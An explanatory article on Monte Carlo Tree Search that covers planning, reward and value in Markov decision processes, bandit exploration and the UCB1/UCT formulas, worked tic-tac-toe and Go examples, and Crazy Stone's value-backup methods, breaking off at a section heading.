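# Monte Carlo Tree Search and its need for a reward signal

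## What are planning, reward and value?

Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) is a method computer programs use for planning, which means choosing an action by working out beforehand what could follow from it. A program running MCTS plays out many possible futures, scores each one and averages the scores. The method dates from 2006 and became known through the board game Go, but its basic ideas can be illustrated with a much smaller game.

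### A game with three squares left

Suppose the game is tic-tac-toe, X is to move, and the board looks like this, with numbers for the free squares:

```
X  2  O
O  O  X
7  8  X
```

X can mark square 2, 7 or 8. In planning, the board position is called the *state* and the three possible marks are the *actions*. The rules of the game determine the next state for any state and action, so a program can use them as a *simulator* to try a move in memory without making it on the real board.

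If X takes 7, X blocks O's diagonal and threatens to complete the bottom row. The game then ends in a draw if O replies at 8, but X wins if O plays 2. If X takes 2, O can win at once on 7, but the game ends in a draw if O plays 8 instead. If X takes 8, O can also win on 7, but if O plays 2, X wins by completing the bottom row.

These possibilities form a *game tree*. Its *root* is the present position, and every other *node* is the position after a particular sequence of moves. This tree has 14 nodes and six ways for the game to end. To be sure of the best move, X can work backward from the endings, assuming that O always picks the reply that is worst for X. Square 7 then leads to a draw and the other two squares to a loss, so X should take 7. This procedure is called *minimax search*. The computation it requires is proportional to the size of the tree, and as *The Grand Challenge of Computer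 Go*, a 2012 article by Sylvain Gelly and colleagues, explains, the tree grows exponentially with its depth.

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 different complete games, and a computer can easily search them all. Researchers have also applied exhaustive methods to much larger games. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) defines a game as strongly solved when the value of every reachable position is known, and weakly solved when the value of the starting position is known. Connect Four has been strongly solved, and *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) shows how fast the work grows with the board. A board with six columns has about 69 billion positions with six rows, 1.5 trillion with seven and 32 trillion with eight. Othello has roughly 10<sup>28</sup> positions and 10<sup>58</sup> possible games, and Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computer that perfect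 play from the start ends in a draw.

Go has too many positions to search exhaustively. A player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and a typical game lasts around 300 turns. There are more than 10<sup>170</sup> positions, so a machine that examined a billion of them every second would need over 10<sup>161</sup> seconds to get through them all.

A planner facing such a tree can stop after a few moves and estimate how good each position looks, as chess programs long did. That requires a formula for judging unfinished games, and in 2012 the best formulas for Go were still no better than a beginner's judgment. Alternatively, the planner can play on to the end, choosing moves by some quick and possibly random method, and record the result. Each of these continuations is called a *simulation*, or rollout.

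### The Markov decision process

Planning researchers usually write problems of this sort down as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, give it four components:

- a set of states $S$, including a starting state $s_0$;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition model $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
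- a reward function $R(s)$, which attaches a number to reaching state $s$.

An MDP has only one decision-maker, so in the tic-tac-toe example O has to become part of the environment. Suppose O is a beginner who picks a free square at random. After X takes 7, the transition model gives probability ½ to the board where O replies on 2 and ½ to the one where O replies on 8.

"Markov" means that the present state and action must contain everything that affects what happens next. A tic-tac-toe board meets this condition, but a chessboard alone does not quite, because whether a player may castle depends on whether the king has moved earlier. The state in chess must therefore include that fact too.

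*Reward* is the number the function $R$ assigns to an outcome or a step, and the planner tries to make it large on average. In many games it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with 0 for every position before the end. The rules of tic-tac-toe don't specify these values, and Browne and colleagues mention +1, ½ and 0 as another common choice.

### Return, policy and value

Since rewards can arrive at many different steps, the planner needs a single total to aim for. This is the *return*. Counted from time $t$, it is

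$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the next action, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The formula adds up all future rewards, multiplying each one by $\gamma$ for every extra step of waiting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a win on X's next move counts as 1, a win on the move after that as 0.9, and a win one move later as 0.81. Short games can do without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), but tasks that never end usually need it to keep the total finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and to infinity when it is 1.

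A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a way of behaving: it gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The *value* of a state is the return to expect from there under a given policy,

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that might happen while the planner follows $\pi$. The value of an action, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the same average for a planner that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For X's three moves, without discounting, the action values are:

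| X's move | Possible endings | Value if O replies at random | Value if O replies perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | draw or win | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | loss or draw | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 | loss or win | 0 | −1 |

Square 8 is an even bet against the beginner and a blunder against an expert, so a move's value depends on how play continues. It also depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of square 8 against the beginner drops from 0 to −0.05, because the loss would come at once, while the win would come one move later and so be discounted.

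Values at neighbouring nodes depend on each other in a fixed way:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s') + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation. The value of a state is the reward on arrival at the next state plus the discounted value of that next state, averaged over the actions the policy may choose and the states that may follow. For instance, if X also moves at random, the position above is worth the average of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which is 0. The *optimal value*, $v_*(s) = \max_\pi v_\pi(s)$, is the highest value that any policy can achieve from that state. A planner that had the optimal value of every action would only need to pick the action with the highest value.

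In a big tree nobody can compute these numbers exactly, but a program can estimate them. It plays $N$ simulations that begin with action $a$, records the results $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and takes the average:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

If ten random games after square 7 end in six wins and four draws, the estimate is 0.6, while the true figure is 0.5. More games would bring the estimate closer. Estimating a quantity from random samples like this is called "Monte Carlo", after the casino.

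### Trying options or using the best one so far

Simulations take time, so the program also has to decide which moves to simulate. The simplest form of this problem is the *bandit problem*, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", each with its own unknown average payoff. The gambler can learn about a machine only by playing it. The options in a bandit problem are called arms. *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes the problem as an MDP with a single non-terminal state.

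The gambler wants to keep playing the machine that looks best (*exploitation*) but also needs to check that the others are really worse (*exploration*), and no single play can be relied on to do both. Suppose machine A pays 1 with probability 0.6, machine B pays 1 with probability 0.4, and both otherwise pay 0. A gambler who tries each once and then always plays the one with the higher average can get stuck on B. If A pays 0 and B pays 1 on those first tries, A's average stays at 0 while B's remains above 0 however badly B does later, so the gambler never returns to A. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

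The usual measure of the damage is *regret*, the expected payoff lost by not playing the best arm every time:

$$\text{regret after } n \text{ plays} = \mu^* n - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mu_j\, \mathbb{E}[T_j(n)]$$

Here $K$ is the number of arms, $\mu_j$ is the average payoff of arm $j$, $\mu^*$ is the best of these averages, and $T_j(n)$ is the number of times the gambler has played arm $j$. Someone who spends 30 of 100 plays on machine B has a regret of 60 − 54 = 6. For the gambler stuck on B, regret grows by 0.2 with every play. With good rules, it grows much more slowly. Browne and colleagues cite a result by Lai and Robbins that, for a large class of payoff distributions, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of $n$ under any rule. Simple rules such as UCB1, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average, come within a constant factor of that limit.

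In Monte Carlo Tree Search, choosing a move at each node is a multi-armed bandit problem, where the arms are the possible moves and the payoffs are the results of simulations.

### Three kinds of feedback

All of the formulas above assume that each outcome has a number attached, but judgements about outcomes can also take other forms.

An *absolute reward* is a score given to one outcome without comparing it to others, on a scale shared by the whole tree. An example is the +1 for winning a game of tic-tac-toe. If a programmer's rough formula rates each unfinished chess position separately on the same scale, a rating of 0.7 is an absolute reward even if the formula is badly wrong.

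An *ordinal reward* is a grade whose order has meaning but whose distance from other grades does not. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2021) gives the example of a medical treatment after which the patient is healthy, unchanged or dead. These outcomes are easy to rank, but averaging them requires numbers, and any choice of numbers fixes how many cures make up for one death. Suppose a treatment cures 60 patients in 100 and kills the other 40. If a cure scores 1, no change scores 0 and a death scores −1, the treatment averages 0.2, which is better than leaving everyone unchanged. If a death scores −10 instead, the treatment averages −3.4, which is worse than leaving everyone unchanged, even though the ranking of the outcomes is the same.

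A *relative preference* is a judgment about which of two outcomes is better. For example, a reader looks at two translations of the same sentence and says that the second is better. Neither translation gets a score, and both may be poor. People can often give this kind of feedback when they cannot give the others. Joppen and colleagues cite evidence that humans are better at picking the better of two states than at putting an exact value on one.

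Ordinal and relative feedback are easy to confuse because both rank outcomes as better or worse. Ordinal feedback grades each outcome separately, so a planner can learn something from a single trial, whereas relative feedback is a preference between two outcomes. Bandit researchers study relative feedback as the *dueling bandit* problem. Preferences can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which is impossible for grades on one scale.

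Scores are easy to convert into preferences. In their experiments, Joppen and colleagues scored puzzle positions numerically, then gave their planner only the information about which of two scores was higher. Converting preferences into scores requires further assumptions, because a preference doesn't include how much better one option is.

### What "unsupervised setting" means

In tic-tac-toe, the rules determine who has won. Other tasks may have labelled examples, a metric, or a program that checks the answer. Any of these counts as *ground truth*, which the search can use to measure how good a result really is on the task. Many tasks have no ground truth. *UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses one of them, searching for better prompts (the written instructions that people give to a language model) for open-ended questions. It defines its unsupervised setting as one with no ground-truth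 reward function, where the only supervision is a set of noisy comparisons between pairs of responses. Here, *unsupervised* is used slightly more broadly for any task in which the search has no ground truth to score its candidates, whatever other feedback it may have.

That is different from *unsupervised learning*, the branch of machine learning that looks for structure in unlabelled data, such as groups of similar customers in a shop's sales records. A search in the unsupervised setting still has a goal and receives judgements on how well it is doing, but no one can treat those judgements as correct.

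Feedback can be absolute or relative whether or not there is a ground truth. For example, a language model asked to mark an essay out of ten produces an absolute reward with no ground truth behind it, while a chess match between two programs has a real result that only measures them relative to each other.

Classic MCTS averages numbers, so absolute rewards suit it whether or not they are accurate. Grades cannot be averaged. Preferences compare outcomes instead of scoring each one, and Peng and colleagues note that local comparisons, between one candidate and its neighbour in the tree, do not by themselves produce a consistent scale for the whole tree.

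## How does one round of Monte Carlo Tree Search work?

A program running MCTS keeps part of the game tree in memory, normally starting with only the root, and often runs thousands of rounds before each move. In each round, it walks down the stored tree (selection), adds a node (expansion), plays the game out from there (simulation) and records the result in the nodes it passed on the way (backpropagation).

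Each node $v$ stores a visit count $N(v)$, the number of rounds that have passed through it, and a reward sum $W(v)$, the total of those rounds' results. The average result, $W(v)/N(v)$, is the estimate of the node's value. If a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the reward sum is the number of wins plus half the number of draws.

In outline, the whole program looks like this:

```
repeat until time runs out:
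    v = root; path = [root]

    # selection
    while v is not a finished game and every move from v has a node:
        v = the child of v with the highest index
        add v to path

    # expansion
    if v is not a finished game:
        v = a new node for one untried move, with N = 0 and W = 0
        add v to path

    # simulation
    play random moves from v until the game ends

    # backpropagation
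    for each node u in path:
        N(u) = N(u) + 1
        W(u) = W(u) + result for the player whose move led to u

play the move whose node has the most visits
```

### Selection and expansion

During selection, the program uses the counts and sums of a node's children to compute an *index* for each child, which is its average plus a bonus for uncertainty. It moves to the child with the highest index and repeats this until it reaches a node with an untried move or the end of a game. Without the bonus, the search could get stuck like the gambler on machine B. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) describes this weakness.

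A move without a node has no average yet, so programs usually treat its index as infinite. Every move from a node then gets one simulation before any move gets a second. This takes many rounds in Go. With 200 legal moves, the first 200 rounds try each move from the root once, and trying every reply to each of them once takes about 40,000 more. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, describe an alternative called progressive widening, in which the program considers only some of the moves at first and adds more as the node's visit count rises.

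Expansion creates a node for an untried move and sets both of the node's statistics to zero, without using rewards. Most programs add one node per round, but a program can store all the children of a position at once, or wait until a position has had several visits before storing its children. According to Chaslot's thesis chapter *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), these choices generally have little effect on playing strength, and waiting saves memory.

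### Simulation and backpropagation

From the new node, the program plays to the end of the game and stores only the result, not the positions along the way. In the simplest version, it picks random legal moves for both sides, which requires only the rules of the game.

The search can also stop a simulation early and estimate how good the unfinished position is. Gelly and Silver explain that this makes simulations faster and their results less variable, but adds the estimate's errors. It can help in games such as backgammon and Scrabble, where people can write an accurate evaluation formula. In Go, the added error usually outweighs the gain, so it is better to play the simulation to the end.

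Random play often includes bad moves, so Go programs came to favour captures and familiar local patterns in their simulations. Chaslot writes that applying this knowledge takes time, which leaves the program with fewer simulations, and that the simulations become too alike to be informative if the program almost always picks the same move in a given position. A simulation policy also needs to be tested within the tree search, because one policy can beat another in direct games without making the search that uses it any stronger.

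Backpropagation takes the result back along the path to the root. Each node on the path gains one visit, and its reward sum grows by the result. Some programs store the average $Q$ in place of the sum and correct it after each new result $z$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{z - Q}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the visit count including the new visit. A node with 2 wins in 4 visits has an average value of 0.5. Another win raises it to 0.5 + (1 - 0.5)/5 = 0.6, which equals 3 wins in 5 visits.

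Outside board games, rewards can also come before the end of a simulation. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) handle this by passing the return up the tree, so that each action is credited only with its own reward and the discounted rewards that follow. If one action earns 2, the next earns 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the later action is credited with 10 and the earlier one with 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

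In a two-player game, a good result for one player is a bad result for the other. The outline above handles this by storing every result from the side of the player whose move led to the node. A win for Black adds 1 to the nodes Black moved into and 0 to the nodes White moved into. If results are on a scale from −1 to +1, the program changes the sign at each level on the way up. Gelly and Silver's pseudocode instead keeps all the statistics from Black's side. Black chooses the move with the highest average plus bonus, and White chooses the move with the lowest average minus bonus. White's bonus is subtracted because it is meant to make uncertain moves more attractive, and lower values are better for White. For games with more players, Browne and colleagues give a version that passes a list of rewards, one per player, up the tree.

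### Deriving the uncertainty bonus

The index most programs use comes from the bandit problem. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proposed it in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* under the name UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Suppose a gambler has made $n$ plays, $n_j$ of them on arm $j$, and arm $j$ has paid $\bar{X}_j$ on average. The arm's true mean $\mu_j$ may be higher than $\bar{X}_j$ if the gambler has been unlucky. UCB1 adds a margin $c$ large enough that $\mu_j$ almost certainly lies below $\bar{X}_j + c$, then plays the arm with the highest upper limit.

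Hoeffding's inequality supplies the margin. For $s$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$, it limits the probability that their average falls short of the mean by $c$ or more:

$$P\left(\bar{X} \le \mu - c\right) \le e^{-2sc^2}$$

After 100 plays, for example, the chance that the average is at least 0.2 too low is at most $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 3,000. The inequality holds for any distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, so the gambler doesn't need to know how the machines work.

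Auer and colleagues allow an error probability of $n^{-4}$, which shrinks quickly as the plays add up. Setting the bound equal to this figure, with $s = n_j$, and solving for $c$ gives the bonus:

$$e^{-2 n_j c^2} = n^{-4} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2 n_j c^2 = 4 \ln n \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

The UCB1 index of arm $j$ is therefore

$$\bar{X}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

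The fourth power comes from the proof that UCB1 wastes few plays. To compare a worse arm with the best one, the proof must cover every combination of play counts the two arms could have by play $n$. There are at most $n^2$ combinations, and in each, either arm's average could be too far from its true mean. The error probabilities for play $n$ therefore add up to at most $n^2 \times 2n^{-4} = 2/n^2$, and the total over all plays is at most $\pi^2/3$. With a third power, this bound would grow without limit.

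What comes out of the proof is a limit on how often the gambler can be expected to play a worse arm. If the arm's mean is $\Delta$ below the best one, the limit is

$$\frac{8 \ln n}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

For the two slot machines described earlier, which pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, $\Delta$ is 0.2. In 10,000 plays, UCB1 uses the worse machine at most about 1,850 times on average. For 1,000 plays, the formula gives a limit above 1,000, which rules nothing out.

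UCB1 also keeps the gambler from staying stuck on machine B after A failed on its only play. As the gambler keeps playing B, B's bonus shrinks and A's slowly grows. Even if B pays out every time, the gambler returns to A by the seventh play.

### A choice between three moves

To see UCB1 at work in a tree, suppose Black is to move at the root and has three moves, A, B and C. After ten simulations A has 4 wins in 6 visits, B has 1 in 3 and C has 0 in 1. (UCB1 would have gone back to C before the tenth simulation, so imagine that the program used some other rule up to this point.) With $n = 10$, the indices are:

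| Move | Wins / visits | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 6 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.54 |
| B | 1 / 3 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| C | 0 / 1 | 0.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The program picks C, even though it is the only move that has never won. One lost game is very little evidence, so C gets a large bonus.

If C wins this time, its record becomes 1 in 2 and its index drops to 2.05, still well above B's 1.60 and A's 1.56, so C gets the next round as well. If C loses, its index drops to 1.55 and the program tries B next, even though A wins twice as often as B. The indices of A and B have risen slightly, although neither move was visited, because $n$ has increased from 10 to 11.

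All of these indices are above 1, although a move's win rate cannot exceed 1. With so few visits, the indices are too loose to be informative as upper limits, and only their order matters. A move that wins half its games needs 56 of 1,000 visits before its index falls below 1.

### The UCT formula

Kocsis and Szepesvári had the idea of treating every node in the tree as a separate bandit problem and applying UCB1 to each. They named the method UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". Their index for child $j$ of a node is

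$$\bar{X}_j + 2 C_p \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to the node, $n_j$ is the number of visits to the child, and $C_p$ is a positive constant. With $C_p = 1/\sqrt{2}$, this is exactly UCB1.

Kocsis and Szepesvári needed an adjustable constant, $C_p$, because a move's average result drifts as the program finds better replies further down the tree, whereas a slot machine's average payout stays the same. Black's move may look excellent until the search finds White's one good answer, after which most simulations through that move go badly for Black. Hoeffding's inequality assumes a fixed mean, so it does not directly cover this case. Kocsis and Szepesvári showed that a suitable $C_p$ still gives the same $n^{-4}$ error probabilities, which is a step in their proof that the search eventually finds the best move.

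In practice people set the constant by experiment, and they write the formula in several ways. *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) uses a common modern form that puts a single constant $C$ in front of $\sqrt{\ln n / n_j}$. Its default is $C = \sqrt{2}$, which again gives UCB1. Browne and colleagues put an extra 2 under the square root, so the same value of $C_p$ gives a bonus about 1.4 times as large in their version. Anyone copying a constant between programs therefore has to check which formula it was set for.

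Changing the constant can easily change the choice. With $C = 0.5$, the indices in the example are 0.98 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.76 for C, so the program stays with A. It chooses C instead when the constant is above about 0.74.

The shape of the bonus can also be changed. In experiments on artificial game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári used a bonus that shrinks with depth, since values settle faster in games without chance. Auer and colleagues replaced the fixed 2 in UCB1 with an estimate of how much each arm's rewards vary. This version, UCB1-Tuned, did substantially better in nearly all of their experiments, though they could not prove a regret bound for it. Go programmers later used it in trees. Couëtoux and colleagues doubt that the choice of bandit rule matters much in a large problem. They think Go knowledge in the simulations and in the tree contributes far more to a program's strength.

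### How one result moves up the tree

The tree now has a second level for White's replies. White has two replies to A, A1 and A2, and the program has not yet tried any reply to C. It selects C, creates a node C1 for one of White's replies, and plays a random game from there, which Black wins. The table shows every node's record before and after this round, except for the replies to B. Each record is from the perspective of the player who made the move.

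| Node | Move by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | – | 10 visits | 11 visits |
| A | Black | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
| A1 | White | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| A2 | White | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| B | Black | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
| C | Black | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| C1 | White | – | 0 / 1 |

The same game counts as a win at C and a loss at C1. Nothing changes at A or B because they are not on the path.

A has six visits but its replies have only five in total, because the program ran one simulation from A when it created that node. Black won that simulation, both games through A1, and one of the three through A2, which makes four wins in all.

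When the search next reaches A, it chooses a reply for White. With $n = 6$, the index is 1.34 for A1 and 1.76 for A2, so it picks A2, which has had better results for White. A program that failed to switch sides would use Black's averages here and get 2.34 for A1 and 1.43 for A2. It would then keep simulating A1, the reply that loses for White, and greatly overestimate how good A is for Black.

If the program handles the two sides correctly, A2 gets a growing share of the visits as long as it keeps doing better, and the average at A moves toward the result of White's better reply. Minimax search takes the minimum or maximum over the replies, whereas this program only averages their results, most of which come from the moves that have done well.

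### Which move to play

When time runs out, the program has to choose a real move, and exploration is no longer useful. Chaslot lists four ways of choosing:

- the move with the highest average;
- the move with the most visits;
- the move that leads on both counts, with more simulations if there isn't one;
- the move with the highest *lower* confidence bound, meaning its average minus a margin for uncertainty.

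These ways of choosing a move usually agree, but not always. Suppose that C, from the example, wins its next three simulations. UCB1 selects it three times in a row, so C then has 3 wins in 4 (0.75), while A still has 4 in 6 (0.67). The program would play C if it chose by highest average, but A if it chose by most visits. It would also play A if it chose by lower confidence bound, which is −0.26 for A and −0.38 for C if the margin is the same size as the UCB1 bonus.

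Programs commonly play the most-visited move because a high average can come from a few lucky games, whereas a move gets many visits only by keeping a high index for a long time. In tests with the Go program Mango, Chaslot found no significant difference between the four methods when the program had enough simulations for each move. When it had less than about a second to choose a move, picking the highest average was significantly weaker than the other methods. The Go program Erica kept searching whenever the most-visited move did not also have the highest average. Browne and colleagues report that this raised its winning rate against GNU Go from 47 to 55 per cent.

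The rule that guides the simulations doesn't quite fit this last choice. UCB1 is meant for a gambler who loses money on every bad play, but simulating a bad move takes no more computer time than simulating a good one. Only the quality of the final move matters at the root. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study this version of the problem, in which the gambler experiments for free and then recommends one arm. They measure success by *simple regret*, the gap between the mean of the best arm and the mean of the recommended one.

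Bubeck and colleagues proved that the less a rule loses during the experiments, the worse its guarantee for the final recommendation can be. With UCB1, simple regret falls no faster than some power of $n$, but it falls exponentially if the gambler plays all arms equally often and recommends the one with the highest average. This comparison applies to large numbers of plays, and they also found that UCB-type rules can do better when the number is small or moderate.

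Giving every move the same number of simulations would also work badly lower in the tree. Coulom (2006) notes in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that the aim there is to estimate a position's value accurately, so the best move should get more simulations than the rest. If White's two replies to A always got equal numbers of simulations, half the games in A's average would be ones in which White played the worse reply.

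### Uneven growth and stopping early

Since selection favours moves with good results, the tree grows much deeper in some places than in others. Suppose Black has two moves that win 60 and 40 per cent of their simulations, and that, for simplicity, these rates stay fixed. In the long run UCB1 keeps the two moves' indices roughly equal, because the move with the higher index gets the next visit, which lowers its index. Setting the indices equal after 10,000 rounds gives about 9,690 visits to the better move and 310 to the worse one.

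Each round that passes through a node adds one new node below it, unless the round reaches a finished game inside the tree. The part of the tree under the better move therefore has about 9,690 nodes, and the part under the worse move has about 310. The same imbalance develops at every level below. But the bonus of a rarely tried move keeps growing with $\ln n$, so the program never abandons a move and can recover from unlucky early results.

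The program can stop after any round and still have an answer, because each result immediately updates the statistics at the root. Computer scientists call this an *anytime* algorithm. Minimax search can approximate it by searching two moves deep, then three, then four, but new information comes only when a whole level is complete. With MCTS, a tournament program can use any amount of its remaining time on a move, though an answer after 50 rounds will be less reliable than one after 50,000.

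### What the program has to know about the game

MCTS needs a simulator that can sample chance events, but it doesn't need their probabilities. In backgammon, for instance, the program can roll simulated dice without listing the possible rolls. Chaslot gives three conditions for using the method: the payoffs must lie within fixed limits, the rules must be known, and simulations must end fairly quickly.

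MCTS doesn't need a handwritten formula for judging unfinished positions, which was its main attraction in Go. Ordinary minimax search had already used random games instead of such formulas, but this took an enormous amount of computing time. Chaslot considers a chess program that examines a million positions in about a second. If it judged each position by playing 10,000 random games, at 100,000 games per second, the same search would take about 28 hours. MCTS avoids this by playing only one game from each new node and adding to the averages on later visits, which are mostly to promising parts of the tree. It needs outside judgement only for the result at the end of each game, which the rules provide in Go.

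## Does averaging random games lead to the best move?

If every move after the first is random, a bad move can have the best average however many games the program plays. Suppose Black has a trap move that wins against nine of White's ten possible replies but loses to the tenth. Against random replies the trap wins 90 per cent of games, so it looks better than a solid move that wins 70 per cent whatever White does. Playing more games only makes the 90 per cent estimate more precise, but a good opponent will always find the tenth reply.

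MCTS can escape the trap because it stores White's replies and simulates the good one more and more often, which lowers the trap's average towards 0. Researchers did not prove under what conditions this is certain to happen until well after 2006, and the average can take a very long time to fall.

### From random games to a growing tree

Go programmers turned to random games because handwritten evaluation failed even on small boards. Coulom points out that on a 9×9 board, Go has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per position, yet programs using chess methods could not beat experienced humans. A chess program can stop its search at a quiet position, where no capture is pending, and evaluate it. A Go program has no such stopping point because most Go positions stay unsettled even when neither player can capture anything.

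Playing to the end of the game avoids the problem, and Bernd Brügmann had tried this in Go by 1993. Bruno Bouzy later combined random games with a tree. His method searched one level deeper at a time and kept only the best-looking moves after each level. He also used "progressive pruning", which permanently discards a move once it is statistically unlikely to be the best. This saved many simulations, but it could discard a good move too early, because a move can look bad in random games until the search finds the strong follow-up that makes it work.

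In Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, every random game started at the root, passed through the stored tree and updated it, with no separate tree and simulation phases. The program could therefore shift its effort after any game and never had to discard a move. Each node stored the number of games, the sum of their results and the sum of the squared results, so the program could calculate how much the results varied.

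The result of each game was its final score in points, so a win by 20 points added ten times as much to a node's sum as a win by 2. A program that records only wins and losses counts the two games equally.

### Crazy Stone's selection rule

Once a node had as many visits as the board has points (81 on a 9×9 board), Crazy Stone picked moves there at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$u_i = \exp\left(-2.4\,\frac{\mu_0 - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_i^2)}}\right) + \varepsilon_i$$

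Here $\mu_0$ is the estimated value of the best-looking move, $\mu_i$ is the estimated value of move $i$, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are their variances, which measure how uncertain the two estimates are. The numerator is the number of points by which move $i$ trails. The denominator grows with the uncertainty, which reduces the effect of a deficit. The exponential converts the ratio to a weight between 0 and 1, with 1 for the best-looking move. Coulom chose the constant 2.4 so that the weights roughly follow the probability, under a normal distribution, that move $i$ is actually better.

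For example, suppose the best move averages 5 points, another averages 2, and both have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3. The second move's weight is $e^{-1.2}$, or 0.30, so the program simulates it about 30 times for every 100 simulations of the best move. If both standard deviations fall to 1, the weight falls to 0.03.

The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is a floor that keeps every move in play:

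$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{0.1 + 2^{-i} + a_i}{N}$$

The moves are numbered from 0 to $N$ in decreasing order of value, so $2^{-i}$ gives a little extra to the runners-up. The term $a_i$ is 1 if the move puts stones in *atari*, threatening to capture them on the next turn, and 0 otherwise. Far down the list, an atari move gets a floor 11 times as high as a non-atari move. Averages over random games tend to be too low for atari moves because the value of these moves depends on the follow-up. Coulom found this formula by trial and error, after studying the program's tactical mistakes.

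The program calculated the variance as if it had played one extra game with an extreme result, so that a few unlucky games would not rule out a new move. After one real game on a 9×9 board, this gives a standard deviation of about 115 points.

### Averaging results or taking the best

The program also needs a rule for estimating a node's value from the games below it. The average of all the games is too low, because it includes games in which the player to move tried inferior moves. If the best move is worth 6 points and gets 80 per cent of the visits, and the only other move is worth −4, the average is 4 instead of 6.

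Using the value of the best-looking move instead tends to overestimate the position, because that move may only have been lucky. Suppose two moves each win half their games and the program has played one game with each. The higher of the two averages is 1 if either game is a win, which happens with probability ¾, so its expected value is 0.75, although both moves are worth 0.5. The error grows with more moves and with fewer games per move.

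Coulom measured both errors on 1,500 positions sampled at random from games Crazy Stone had played against itself. He ran 524,288 simulations from each position and recorded the estimate each time the number of simulations doubled. He then compared each estimate with the one after twice as many simulations. The table gives the root mean squared error in points, with the average error in brackets.

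| Simulations | Mean | Mix | Robust max | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.44 (−3.32) | 5.29 (−1.43) | 39.60 (+35.30) | 41.70 (+37.00) |
| 1,024 | 6.26 (−4.86) | 3.06 (+0.13) | 8.82 (+7.41) | 9.48 (+7.91) |
| 8,192 | 2.23 (−0.62) | 1.85 (+0.32) | 2.42 (+1.07) | 2.78 (+1.47) |
| 65,536 | 2.03 (−0.50) | 1.70 (+0.01) | 1.88 (+0.01) | 1.83 (+0.23) |
| 262,144 | 1.85 (−0.58) | 1.39 (−0.02) | 1.51 (+0.07) | 1.49 (+0.25) |

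"Robust max" uses the value of the most-visited move, whose lead is less likely to be due to luck. The mean is far better than the max when there are few simulations, but the max becomes better somewhere between 32,768 and 65,536 simulations.

"Mix" combines the robust max with the mean. On a 9×9 board it treats the mean as 162 extra games and averages them with the games of the leading move. If 80 of a node's 200 simulations went through the leading move, the mean makes up 67 per cent of the estimate. With 900 of 1,200 simulations through that move, the share of the mean drops to 15 per cent. (Beyond 1,296 simulations, the number of extra games grows in proportion to the total.)

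Mix had the lowest error at nearly every budget and was never worse than the others. But Coulom took the reference values from a longer search that also used Mix, which probably favours it. The experiment also measures only how well a short search predicts a longer one, so the error is zero when both give a position the same wrong value.

The usual form of MCTS went back to the plain average, which becomes accurate once the best move has most of the visits. Other researchers have continued to look for a method between the average and the maximum. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) uses the power mean, which raises each move's value to a power $p$, averages the results in proportion to visits and takes the $p$-th root. The power mean equals the ordinary average when $p = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. If one move is worth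 0.8 and has three quarters of the visits, and another is worth 0.4 and has the rest, the power mean is 0.70 for $p = 1$ and 0.75 for $p = 4$.

### How strong was Crazy Stone?

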